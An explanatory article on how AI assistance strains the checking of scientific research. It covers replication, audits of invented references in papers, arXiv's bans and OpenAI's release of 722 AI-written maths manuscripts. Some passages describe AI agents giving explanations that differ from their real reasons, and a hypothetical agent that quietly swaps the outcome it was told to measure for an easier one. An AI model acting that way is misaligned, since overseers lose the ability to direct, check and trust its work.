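# Verification, incentive and control failures in AI-assisted scientific research

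## How research is checked, and three ways AI assistance can fail it

Scientists make claims about the world and then try to find out which of them are wrong. The researcher who made the claim, the co-authors, a journal's editors and reviewers, and later scientists who repeat the work all share the checking. In the past few years, large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, have taken on a growing part of the work that produces claims. They search the literature, write code, analyse data and draft papers. Some work as research agents, AI systems that carry out many steps of a study, such as coding, experiments and writing, without a person approving each one. Checking has sped up much less than production, and in some fields hardly at all.

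### One claim and its checks

Gary Peltz, a researcher at Stanford University, was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, the scarring that leads to cirrhosis. Peltz picked two candidates from the literature and decades of experience. Co-Scientist, an AI agent that generates and ranks hypotheses, picked three. In tests on live human liver cells neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of the agent's three blocked the scarring. The story comes from Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), and the company built the agent, so some caution is in order; five drugs is also a very small sample. But "this drug blocks liver fibrosis" is a good claim to follow. What has to happen before other scientists can rely on it? (The steps after the cell test are the usual ones for a claim of this sort, not a history of this one.)

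At the idea stage, where AI use is already common, there is little to check beyond whether the idea deserves a test. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academics on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Academics exploring a direction often asked the model what to investigate, while those with a specific question more often brought their own idea to refine. OpenAI's web summary of the work, also titled *Science at the Frontier*, reports that 68% used ChatGPT to develop research ideas. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) covers some 207,000 research sessions with its model Claude. Only 4.2% of the sessions in the ordinary Claude apps were for ideas and hypotheses, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). Both figures can be right, since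 many researchers may each use AI for ideas only occasionally.

The author then checks the work by running the cell test and the controls, reviewing the analysis and reading the cited papers. Catching an error takes the least effort at this stage, which is also where AI now does the most work. Data analysis made up 33.7% of the Claude sessions and 48.1% of those in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, against an estimated 27.6% of researchers' working time. Liao and colleagues found that scientists followed up on the output after about a third of requests, and more often when the task needed more expertise. This is a rough measure of checking at best, because a follow-up may only be a request for better wording, and the chat does not show whether a scientist tested the answer at the bench.

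Co-authors check research less formally, by looking at the raw data in lab meetings and asking awkward questions. Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, argues that this works because a colleague who keeps giving bad answers loses standing and can lose a career. An agent has no standing or career to lose. It will explain why it dropped a data point, but the explanation may not match its actual reason, so Mo wants automatic records of agents' work to replace the questioning.

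Outsiders can rerun an analysis if the team shares its code and data, but usually they can't. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) gives the main results of SCORE, a programme with US defence funding that tested social and behavioural science papers from 2009 to 2018. Data were available for only 24% of 600 papers. When both data and code had been shared, 91% of the papers reproduced at least approximately; when the checkers had to rebuild the dataset from public sources, 38% did. AI could well help at this step, because it makes tests and tidy, reusable code much easier to write, but it also makes it easier to produce code that nobody on the team has read.

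Next, in peer review, a few specialists read the paper and advise the editor. They judge whether the evidence as described supports the claim, but they do not repeat the experiment and usually do not open the code. *Nature* made outside review compulsory only in 1973. Some reviewers now use AI to write their reports, and publishers use it to screen submissions.

Replication, testing the same claim on new data, is the slowest and most expensive check, and the one AI helps with least. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who builds automated virtual labs, told Hall in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the experiments machines can run are mostly in chemistry, and that anything with animals is much harder. Predicting which claims would replicate might be a shortcut. In SCORE, human forecasters did this with 76% to 78% accuracy, but none of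 three automated methods performed consistently well. SCORE began in 2019, so current models may do better.

### What a significant result is worth

Suppose the liver drug does nothing. Treated and untreated cells will still differ a little, because no two dishes of cells are alike. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the drug has no effect, an assumption called the null hypothesis. Many fields treat a p-value below 0.05 as "statistically significant", so a test of a useless drug comes out significant about one time in twenty. The chance that the drug works also depends on how plausible that was before the test, so a p-value of 0.04 does not mean the claim has a 96% chance of being true.

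Now test twenty useless drugs. Each test has a 0.95 chance of correctly finding nothing. If the tests are independent, the chance that all twenty do so is 0.95 multiplied by itself twenty times, or about 0.36:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

If none of the effects being tested are real, twenty independent tests at a threshold of 0.05 have a 64% chance of producing at least one false positive. The standard correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0025 and brings that chance back to about 5%. But readers can apply this correction only if they know how many tests were run, and selective reporting, which means running many analyses and presenting only those that gave the wanted result, hides that number.

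People get tired of running analyses after a few dozen. Mo gives the example of an agent that explores 10,000 configurations overnight. If each one ended in a test of a true null hypothesis, about 500 on average would come out significant at the 5% level, whether or not the tests were independent.

Using AI to generate many more hypotheses can raise the share of findings that are false if a smaller share of the hypotheses are true, even when every test is honest and every result is public. Suppose 100 of 1,000 hypotheses are true, and the tests detect 80% of real effects but also report an effect for 5% of the false hypotheses. The tests yield 80 true findings and 45 false ones, so the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false positives, is 36%. If only 20 of the 1,000 are true, the same tests yield 16 true findings and 49 false ones, and the rate is 75%.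 AI's ideas may not be worse than people's, and in Peltz's small comparison they were better.

### How reliable research was before AI

This arithmetic is not new, and its effects were already visible in the literature. As part of SCORE, Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers. They got a significant result in the original direction for 55.1% of the claims and, weighting by paper, for 49.3% of the papers. The typical effect shrank from a correlation of 0.25 to one of 0.10. The median replication had a better than 99% chance of detecting an effect of the original size, so bad luck with small replications does not explain this. In a subsample of 200 papers, they also looked at every outcome, wanted or not, and found that nearly 90% were significant, which is hard to reconcile with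 honest reporting of everything the researchers tried. Sports science looks worse, with a success rate of 28% in *Estimating the Replicability of Sports and Exercise Science Research*.

A failed replication does not prove the original study wrong, because the replication may be flawed or circumstances may have changed. *Evaluation of replication success* (van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás, 2026) shows that one original study and one replication often provide too little information to settle a claim. The SCORE rate ranges from 28.6% to 74.8%, depending on which of thirteen measures of success is used. Journals have tightened their data-sharing rules since 2018, so today's baseline may be higher.

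Older kinds of AI had already added errors of their own. One is leakage, in which information about the answers gets into the data a model learns from, so the model scores far better than it would on new cases. *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* reports a running count of about 650 affected papers in 30 fields. So a field where half the AI-assisted findings fail to replicate would not obviously be doing worse than before. Blaming AI requires showing that it changed the error rate, the number of errors or the chance of catching them.

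### More ideas than tests

The best single picture of what AI has changed so far is *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech. It combines about 15 million anonymised Gemini interactions, an inventory of 2,690 specialised scientific models and a survey of 637 active scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half of the scientists surveyed use AI every day. About three quarters said it saves them time, on average 6.9 hours a week, according to DeepTech's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026). Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) points out that this average covers only those who reported a net saving. Counting everyone else as zero would lower it to about five hours.

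Scientists spend some of that time checking AI output. Of those who save time, 89% spend more than a tenth of the saving on these checks, and 46% spend more than a quarter, which for the average saver is more than an hour and a half a week. Codreanu and colleagues found that 41% of the scientists had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses than before. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved downstream over two years, towards work such as physical experiments and data collection.

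These are self-reports from a study led by a company that sells AI. The scientists came from online panels, so frequent users may be over-represented, as Hall notes. Nobody measured whether the untested hypotheses were any good, though Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that he suspects many are worth considering. A backlog is not in itself a failure, because untested ideas harm nobody until they are submitted as papers and the queue moves from the lab to the journal.

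Take a journal with 1,000 submissions a year and 10,000 hours of reviewing, or ten hours a paper. Submissions rise by 40% and reviewing hours by 5%. Now 10,500 hours have to cover 1,400 papers, which leaves seven and a half hours each:

1.05 / 1.40 = 0.75

Reviewers now spend a quarter less time on each paper, although they work more hours in total than before. To get back to ten hours per paper, the journal needs another 3,500 reviewer hours, or its editors must turn away 350 papers without review. If it does neither, undetected errors can grow faster than submissions. Suppose one paper in ten has a serious flaw, and reviewers catch 60% of flaws in ten hours but only 50% in seven and a half (the catch rates are invented for illustration). The number of flawed papers that get through then rises from 40 to 70, a 75% increase, while submissions rise by only 40%. This is hard to fix because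 the author benefits from each extra paper and somebody else does the checking.

AI can do some of the checking in mathematics, where a computer can verify every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean. People still have to understand the proofs, though, and Thang Luong of Google DeepMind expects "proof indigestion". A predicted protein function, on the other hand, has to be tested in a lab and a living system, and cells grow at the same rate however quickly the hypothesis was produced. The strain on checking should therefore differ a great deal by field, which is one reason to distrust any single large estimate of it. Mo extrapolates from the length of the tasks that agents can complete, which has been doubling every four to seven months, and estimates that the gap between output and checking could grow 250-fold to 30,000-fold in five years. But longer tasks don't necessarily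 produce more claims, and the calculation holds human checking capacity fixed.

### Verification, incentive and control failure

A verification failure occurs when a flawed claim enters the scientific record because nobody did the check that would have exposed it, or because the check tested something else. In December 2023, a pair of papers in *Nature* reported over 2.2 million new materials discovered with AI, and 41 that a robotic laboratory had made. *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* recounts how critics soon found that most of the 41 had been misidentified and the rest were already known. The claims had passed peer review at one of the most selective journals, and these problems were found only after publication.

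An incentive failure occurs when an individual or organisation gains from a use of AI that makes the field's results less reliable or less useful. For example, a young researcher who used to send out two careful papers a year might now send out six that nobody has properly checked. The researcher's CV improves without any fraud, and colleagues who still check everything start to look slow. *The Human Guarantee* (Zaccagnino, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), an open letter from early-career geoscientists, warns of this kind of arms race. Aiken (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 58% of researchers used AI tools, up from 37% a year earlier, but only 27% thought they had adequate training in them.

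A control failure occurs when the people responsible for research can no longer direct it, understand it or stop it in time. For example, an AI agent might work for two weeks on a lab's computers and, on the second day, replace the outcome it is supposed to measure with one that is easier to compute. The head of the lab reads a four-page summary at the end, when the budget is gone. Even if the result is correct, this is a control failure, because nobody had a chance to reject the change.

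One kind of failure can easily lead to another. Rewards for volume lead authors to skip checks, so an incentive failure becomes a verification failure. Verification failures can also distort incentives. When papers with leakage go uncorrected, their inflated scores become the mark to beat, and a properly tested model that scores lower is hard to publish, which rewards carelessness in that field. A supervisor who cannot follow an agent's method can still sign off on it without really checking it. If labs give AI the routine work on which junior scientists used to learn, they save money now but may find in ten years that few people can judge the output. Zaccagnino and colleagues raise this as a concern and do not claim to have measured it, and they add that the same automation could free time for mentoring.

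The right remedy depends on which failure came first. Extra reviewers will do little for a field that rewards researchers by the number of papers they publish, and better rewards will not help a supervisor who cannot read the code. Four questions therefore apply to every case. Which check was missing or tested the wrong thing? Who benefited? Who could have intervened, and when? What was the first sign that someone could have acted on before the retractions and failed replications?

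## Invented references in published papers

Checking whether a cited paper exists takes a minute or two with a search engine and requires no laboratory, no data and very little expertise. Invented references, which are citations to works that do not exist, are therefore useful to count, because each one in print got past authors, an editor and reviewers who could all have easily caught it. Several teams have counted them, and their results differ by a factor of more than twenty.

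### How a chatbot makes up a source

A language model writes by predicting which words are likely to come next. Without a search tool, a chatbot writes references this way too, without looking up the paper. The reference is often correct for a famous paper, because the training data contained it many times. On a narrow topic, however, the most likely words come from several different papers, so the chatbot mixes their details into one reference.

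*The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) examines an invented reference that mixes real and false details. It cites a 2022 review of single-session mental health treatments by Schleider, Abel and Weisz. Schleider does work on such treatments, and Abel and Weisz have published with Schleider. The volume number fits the year, the page numbers fit the volume, and the DOI (the permanent identifier of a publication) starts the way that journal's DOIs do, but the review does not exist. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, produced the reference in an experiment in which it wrote six literature reviews with 176 references, nearly 20% of them invented.

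Asking for more references may lead a model to produce more invalid ones. Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, generated 36 academic-style documents with four AI systems and found more invalid references when the prompt set stricter citation requirements. This fits the mechanism, since a model that is asked for ten sources but can recall only three will still make up the other seven.

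Search tools built for academics first search a database, then have a language model write an answer from the results, and finally use ordinary code to confirm that every citation is on the list of retrieved papers. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, ran 100 references from two such tools, Consensus and Undermind, through a checker. It flagged seven as suspicious, and Tay found that all seven were real papers with faulty details. The test was small and informal, but its result agrees with those of the few earlier tests.

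Authors can also end up with an invented reference when they use a chatbot only to improve their wording. Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, described such a case to 林 (2026) in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*. Topaz used a chatbot to polish a commentary and, knowing about the problem, checked all the references. After several rounds of revision and checking, the journal's editor queried one reference, which turned out to be a fake that the chatbot had added and Topaz had missed.

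Topaz was lucky to have that editor. Reviewers read a reference list mainly to see whether anything important is missing, so a list of familiar names on the right subject looks fine. A broken DOI doesn't stand out either, because about one in four references in medical journals contained some error anyway. Authors often don't check their references. *GhostCite* (2026), a study of citations in computing papers, surveyed 97 researchers and found that 41.5% pasted in ready-made reference entries without checking them. Adding reviewers doesn't seem to solve this. At NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, three to five experts read each paper, yet *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) analysed 100 invented references from 53 accepted papers.

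### The *Lancet* audit

Topaz's near miss led to a much larger check. In *Fabricated citations*, Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026) started with 2,471,758 open-access papers from January 2023 to mid-February 2026 in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. These papers had 125.6 million references. The researchers kept the 97.1 million with a PubMed ID, the number that the PubMed index gives each article it lists.

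Their software looked up each number and compared the article it belonged to with the one named in the reference. When the two did not match, a filter removed garbled text, and a language model set aside anything that looked like a sloppy version of a real title. The team then searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, and counted a reference as fabricated only if none of the four listed its title.

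The team found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. About one paper in 2,828 had at least one in 2023. By 2025 the rate had risen to one in 458, and among papers from January to mid-February 2026 it was one in 277. The number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers rose from about 4 in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026, most steeply from mid-2024. Chatbots spread in late 2022 and 2023, and biomedical papers take 100 to 200 days to get from submission to publication, so the timing roughly fits AI as a cause but does not prove it. The team also mentions other possible explanations, including paper mills, which are businesses that mass-produce papers or sell authorship, and changes in which journals the archive indexes.

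In a blind check of 500 entries, three reviewers found that about 91% of the references the system called fabricated were fabricated. Some 360 of the 4,046 may therefore be genuine. These false positives may hide part of the increase, and they do not weaken the trend. If they were spread evenly over the period, they would make up over a third of the low 2023 rate and almost none of the 2026 rate, and the true increase would be closer to twentyfold. The team did not measure how many fabricated references the system missed.

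Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the affected papers remained in the literature uncorrected, which leaves about 45 on which publishers had acted. Many of the papers were only months old, though, and their publishers may not have known about the invented references. The figure is therefore better evidence of how rarely anyone had noticed them than of how publishers respond once told.

### The excess over the pre-AI baseline

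Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, measured how many references in papers from before chatbots existed could not be found, and how many more could not be found in later papers. They did not try to prove that any particular reference was fake. Their 111 million references came from 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central and three archives of preprints, which are papers that authors post publicly before peer review.

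The matching went in steps:

1. Software extracted the title from each reference and searched for it in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large databases of scholarly work. This matched 95.1% of the references.
2. A language model removed entries that were probably not academic works, such as news articles. That cut the unmatched share from 4.9% to 2.33%.
3. The team extracted the remaining titles again, more carefully, and repeated the search, which left 1.54%.
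4. They looked up what was left in Google Scholar. A reference passed if the work was there, or if several papers had cited something with the same title.

Some real references fail all four steps, because they are in a small journal that nobody indexes or because the software misread the title. This share stayed roughly flat from 2020 to late 2022, so Zhao and colleagues treated it as the method's ordinary error and attributed the growth since then to AI:

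estimated invented references = (unmatched share now − unmatched share before) × number of references

Take an archive with a million references, and suppose that 0.60% had no match before chatbots and 0.87% have none now (both percentages are invented for illustration). The excess is 0.27%, or 2,700 references. Nobody can tell from this which 2,700 of the 8,700 unmatched references are the invented ones. For August 2025, the last month of data, Zhao and colleagues estimated:

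| Archive | References checked | Invented share | Invented references that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv (physics, mathematics, computing) | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social sciences, law, humanities) | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (journal articles, 10% sample) | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If the trends continued to the end of the year, the total for 2025 was 146,932. The authors call this estimate conservative, and it does leave out some invented references. A reference counts as matched if its title is real, even if every author is wrong, or if its title is invented but several papers have already cited it. But the estimate also depends on the rate of ordinary error staying constant. In the example above, if authors had begun citing more preprints too new to be in the databases, and this alone had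 raised the unmatched share from 0.60% to 0.70%, the excess would shrink by more than a third, from 0.27% to 0.17%. Drift of this kind is unlikely to explain most of the rise, because arXiv subfields where abstracts show more signs of AI writing also have more unmatched references (r = 0.44), and the same holds for individual papers.

### Why the two counts are so far apart

In their *Lancet* audit, Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 invented references in just over three years. Zhao and colleagues estimate twice that many in a single month in the same archive. Growth over time explains only a little of the difference. The audit covered about 66,000 papers a month and found 51.3 invented references per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025. That rate gives about 340 a month, and Zhao and colleagues' estimate is 24 times as high.

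Most of the gap probably arises because the *Lancet* audit covered only references with a PubMed ID. A paper that does not exist has no PubMed ID, so an invented reference was included only if it carried a made-up ID or one belonging to another paper. All other invented references were among the 28.5 million that the team left out. Those were mostly websites, books and reports, but they could include 100,000 invented articles, which would be less than half a percent of the total. The *Lancet* team also gave uncertain references the benefit of the doubt at every step, while the excess method counts every additional title that nobody can find.

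Naddaf and Quill report a third count, which *Nature*'s news team made with Grounded AI, a company that sells reference checks. They took a random sample of about 4,000 publications from 2025 by five large publishers. The software ranked the publications by risk, and the journalists checked the worst 100 by hand. In 65 of them, at least one reference was to a publication that did not seem to exist. That is 1.6% of the sample, compared with the 0.22% of papers that Topaz and colleagues found for the same year, and it is a minimum because nobody checked the other 3,900 by hand. The comparison is rough, since the sample also included books and fields outside medicine. Still, it suggests that the *Lancet* count is a lower bound and that the true number is much closer to the estimate by Zhao and colleagues.

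Neither audit is much evidence about the newest AI models, because papers published in early 2026 were mostly written with 2025 tools. In late November 2026, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) carried the headline that hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past". That may prove correct, since chatbots now search the web more often, but progress has not been steady. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports a test in which researchers gave eight generations of free ChatGPT models the same hundred or so legal drafting tasks. GPT-5.1 invented 6.57% of its citations, a significant step back. The newer models also cited more sources per document, which leaves more to check.

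### Who makes these errors

Zhao and colleagues compared papers that had unmatched references with other papers from the same field and time. Before 2023, last authors on the affected papers had published 62% fewer papers than those in the comparison group on arXiv and 73% fewer on SSRN, where about half had published nothing. Solo authors and small teams had higher rates of unmatched references than large teams, perhaps because each co-author is another person who might notice them. By 2025, the less experienced authors had caught up with the comparison group, so their output had grown faster.

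Most of the affected papers have only a small number of suspect references, so the problem doesn't seem to come mainly from a few careless or dishonest people. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references have no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half have no match rose by 0.1 points. In the *Lancet* audit, 2,564 of the 2,810 affected papers had only one or two fabricated references, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026).

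Serious offenders do exist, though, and they account for a larger share of the fabricated references than of the affected papers. The other 246 papers had at least three fabricated references each, so together they had at least 738. They had at most 1,482, since each of the 2,564 had at least one. So 9% of the affected papers account for between 18% and 37% of the fabricated references. Topaz and colleagues also found 11 papers in one surgical journal, on subjects from gene editing to gut bacteria, with the same two core authors and 15 fabricated references. These look like the work of a paper mill. Banning serious offenders would help, but it would not address most of the affected papers.

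Invented references tend to credit researchers who have already published widely. In arXiv papers, the real researchers they name have on average 69% more publications than those named in comparable real references. Some researchers discover these references by accident. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse who studies fabricated papers, received a Google Scholar alert that a dental journal had cited him for an article he did not recognise.

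### Whether the findings suffer

The dental paper was about using ChatGPT to estimate the carbon emissions of dental practices. The reference was a garbled version of a real preprint by Cabanac about detecting fraud. A co-author told Naddaf and Quill that ChatGPT had suggested it and that it did not affect the conclusions. This is easy to believe, because a carbon estimate does not depend on research about fraud. The journal corrected the reference in March 2026.

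Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the computer science section of arXiv, takes a stricter view. Dietterich (2026) argued on X that if authors clearly did not check what a model wrote, "we can't trust anything in the paper". This goes too far as an inference about a single paper, as the dental case shows, but it has some support as a rule of thumb. ArXiv's moderators do not systematically check references, yet the manuscripts they rejected had 4.5 times the rate of invented references of those they accepted, so invented references do tend to accompany other problems. Chris Graf, who directs research integrity at Springer Nature, says that some authors can show that, for example, a translation tool caused the error and the rest of the paper is sound, but that more often the references reflect broader problems. An invented reference is a good reason to ask for the data and code. Neither audit tested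 whether the results of the affected papers are sound.

The references in a review article are its evidence, so the excuse that invented references don't affect the findings mostly fails for reviews. David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini, who study research ethics, argue that an invented reference in a review amounts to fabricated data if the conclusions rest on it. The *Lancet* audit found a rate 57% higher in reviews than in other papers (16.7 against 10.6 per 10,000). Reviews have longer reference lists, which could account for much of the difference, so their authors are not necessarily more careless. The worst case that Topaz and colleagues describe is a 2025 paper on a urological surgery technique, in which 18 of the 30 references they could check were fabricated.

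Some of the fabricated references have already reached systematic reviews that inform clinical care, according to an announcement by the University of Eastern Finland, where one of the audit's authors works. Doctors rarely read all the studies behind a treatment. They follow clinical guidelines, which are based on systematic reviews of individual studies. A systematic reviewer who has to copy numbers out of each study will notice that one of them does not exist. But a claim such as "this technique has fewer complications", backed by an invented source, can spread to later papers, because the next author may cite the review for it and never look for the original. Almost all the affected papers were uncorrected, so a guideline author would have had no warning. Neither the audit nor the university reports a patient who was harmed this way.

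### Bans, and how far they reach

Until recently, an author who didn't check their references saved an hour and risked almost nothing. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the invented references submitted to arXiv passed moderation. They also compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with the versions later published in journals, and 85.3% of the invented references were still there. The second figure excludes manuscripts that journals rejected, and some are rejected for fake references. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions for this reason in January 2026. Grounded AI's software flags about ten times as many problems in submissions as in published papers. Journals seem to stop many manuscripts with invented references, but they rarely remove such references from the manuscripts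 they accept.

In May 2026 Dietterich announced that arXiv would ban authors for a year if a submission contained "incontrovertible evidence" that they had not checked a model's output. Such evidence includes invented references and leftover chatbot comments, such as a reminder to fill in the real numbers. After the ban, authors' new work must pass peer review elsewhere before arXiv will accept it. Steinn Sigurðsson, the scientific director of arXiv, told CERN Courier (2026) that authors typically face no further restriction after about three such peer-reviewed papers. All co-authors who agreed to the submission share responsibility, so each has a reason to read the reference list. For collaborations of thousands, arXiv lets the group find and punish the member responsible.

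Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reported that integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that anyone could enforce it at scale. The potential caseload supports their doubts. If each affected paper contained two of the 3,353 invented references of August 2025, arXiv would have had nearly 1,700 cases to judge in that month alone, each requiring incontrovertible evidence. arXiv relies on a detection algorithm and complaints from readers, and Sigurðsson expects any such tool to become outdated quickly as AI models change and authors adapt.

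Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has also limited each author to two submissions a month, including rejected ones. It received 40,363 submissions in September, about twice as many as two years earlier (闻乐, 2026). In October, it received 42,000 new papers, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Few researchers write more than two papers a month, so the limit could not have reduced the total by much.

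Conferences have gone further than most journals. ACL, which runs a leading conference on language technology, found citations to non-existent works in over 100 papers it had already accepted for 2026, and defended rejecting papers on that ground. EMNLP, another conference in the field, now uses GPTZero, a company that sells detection software, to check every reference in every submission. A single unverifiable reference may lead to rejection and a two-year ban for all the paper's authors.

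### Automatic checks

Running a check costs little. Russinovich (2026), in *Phantom References*, puts it at about four cents a paper for one conference, and at that price checking all the papers in the *Lancet* audit would have cost about $100,000. Going through the false alarms is harder. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tried five free tools on 104 references, 33 of which were faulty. RefChecker found the most faulty references, 32 of the 33, but also flagged 36 of the 71 good ones. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms, 20, but missed 15 of the faulty references.

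Such error rates would be impractical in ordinary use, where nearly all references are real. In 100,000 references with 270 invented ones, a tool like RefChecker would catch about 262 and wrongly flag some 50,000. A test on three documents probably exaggerates the problem, and a large screening exercise went much better. For ICLR 2026, another machine-learning conference, GPTZero screened over 700,000 references and passed 9,000 (1.3%) to people for checking, which is a manageable amount of work. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education papers, started with 464 suspicious references and found only 30 that were demonstrably invented.

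The checks also depend on databases that are filling up with fakes. Google Scholar creates entries for works that it finds only in other papers' reference lists, so an invented reference can get its own record, and the next author who looks it up will find it. Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, traced one such reference to papers dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Maiberg (2026), in *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing*, describes 1,655 records on Zenodo, an open repository, that list nonexistent authors and journals. All have real DOIs, because anyone with a free account can get one.

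Topaz and colleagues want publishers to check every reference before peer review, when errors are easiest to correct. Spinellis, in *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references*, would rather remove the incentive to pad reference lists. Under this proposal, conferences would stop requiring long surveys of related work and stop granting extra pages for references, and authors would instead attach a record of an AI-assisted literature search. This would reduce the temptation to cite unread papers, but it would also give readers less help in seeing where authors think their work fits.

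None of these checks tests whether a cited paper supports the sentence that cites it. Zhao and colleagues believe that real papers cited for things they do not show are more common than invented ones and harder to detect. Better tools could hide this problem, because an author could let a chatbot choose the sources, run a reference checker, and submit a list of real papers that nobody on the team has opened.

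## OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics manuscripts

Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, and if a computer accepts it, the theorem is proved. This is a much stronger check than any reference checker provides. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an AI model, fewer than half of them with Lean code. Even critics of the release call some of the mathematics astonishing, but OpenAI left much of the checking to other people.

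### What OpenAI posted

The manuscripts report solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other fields, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI began training the model on 28 August. The company announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems by 21 September. People outside OpenAI cannot use the model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that an average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

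Some of the results are major. One manuscript proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which sets limits on how well computers can approximate the answers to many hard problems. Another reports an advance related to the Riemann hypothesis. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a human would get "an instant Fields Medal" for it. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) quotes him and reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. Roughly nine in ten of them therefore led to nothing in the release.

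The number of failed attempts affects how far to trust a proof that nobody has checked, but not one that a computer has checked. Suppose the model finds correct proofs for 370 of 4,000 problems and writes wrong but convincing proofs for 1% of the other 3,630 (the 1% is invented for illustration). Then 36 of the 406 "solved" problems, or about 9%, are not solved, even though the model wrote misleading proofs for fewer than 1% of the problems it tried. Testing many useless drugs produces false positives in the same way, but a mathematician can find the wrong proofs by checking them.

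OpenAI warned in the repository that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". Fortnow (2026) quotes this warning in *OpenAI Math Collection*, a catalogue of the papers on computer science and related subjects.

### The sign error

Less than a day later, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. A sign error in one of them invalidated one of that manuscript's arguments and broke a construction on which two other manuscripts depended. One of the three was about the algebraicity of Weil classes, a well-known test case for the Hodge conjecture, which is a million-dollar Millennium Prize problem. None of the three had Lean code.

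Lean would have rejected the faulty step, because the formula with the wrong sign does not follow from the line before. Human referees catch sign errors only if they work through the calculation themselves, and few do so in a long paper.

OpenAI had set out a protocol for revisions beforehand and announced the three withdrawals in a public log. Correcting the record within a day compares well with the journals that left nearly all their invented references uncorrected. But three withdrawals are weak evidence about the error rate, since nobody can read 722 manuscripts in a day. Errors can also spread quickly between manuscripts. There are almost two for every problem, and where one builds on another, readers who check only the second may miss a mistake in the first.

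### What Lean checks

Thomas Hales led a team that produced a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack balls. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) explains that a formal proof is one checked all the way down to the rules of logic and the foundations of mathematics. In Lean, an author first states the theorem and defines every object in it that Lean's library lacks, then writes the proof. A small core program called the kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows from the axioms, the definitions or theorems it has already accepted.

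Most authors build on mathlib, a library of nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions written by more than 700 contributors. They can cite a standard inequality from it instead of proving it again.

Formalising proofs used to be extremely slow. The Kepler proof took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, in 13 million lines of code. Hales says autoformalisation, in which an AI reads a paper and writes the formal proof, became practical this year.

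The kernel checks only the Lean code, not the accompanying PDF. If it accepts a proof, the Lean statement is true. Someone still has to check whether that statement matches the theorem in the PDF.

### Kevin Buzzard's four questions

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, has promoted Lean among mathematicians for years. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his Xena Project blog, lists four questions to ask before believing that Lean code proves a paper's theorem.

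"Does the Lean statement match the informal statement?" comes first. Fermat's Last Theorem is about whole numbers, and an obvious way to write it in Lean is:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. It still compiles because Lean doesn't require a statement to be true, but no proof of it will compile, so this slip is fairly harmless. A slip that makes the theorem too easy is worse. If the statement covered only exponents that are multiples of 4, a short proof would compile, because Fermat settled that case in the seventeenth century. A careless reader might then take the file for a proof of the whole theorem.

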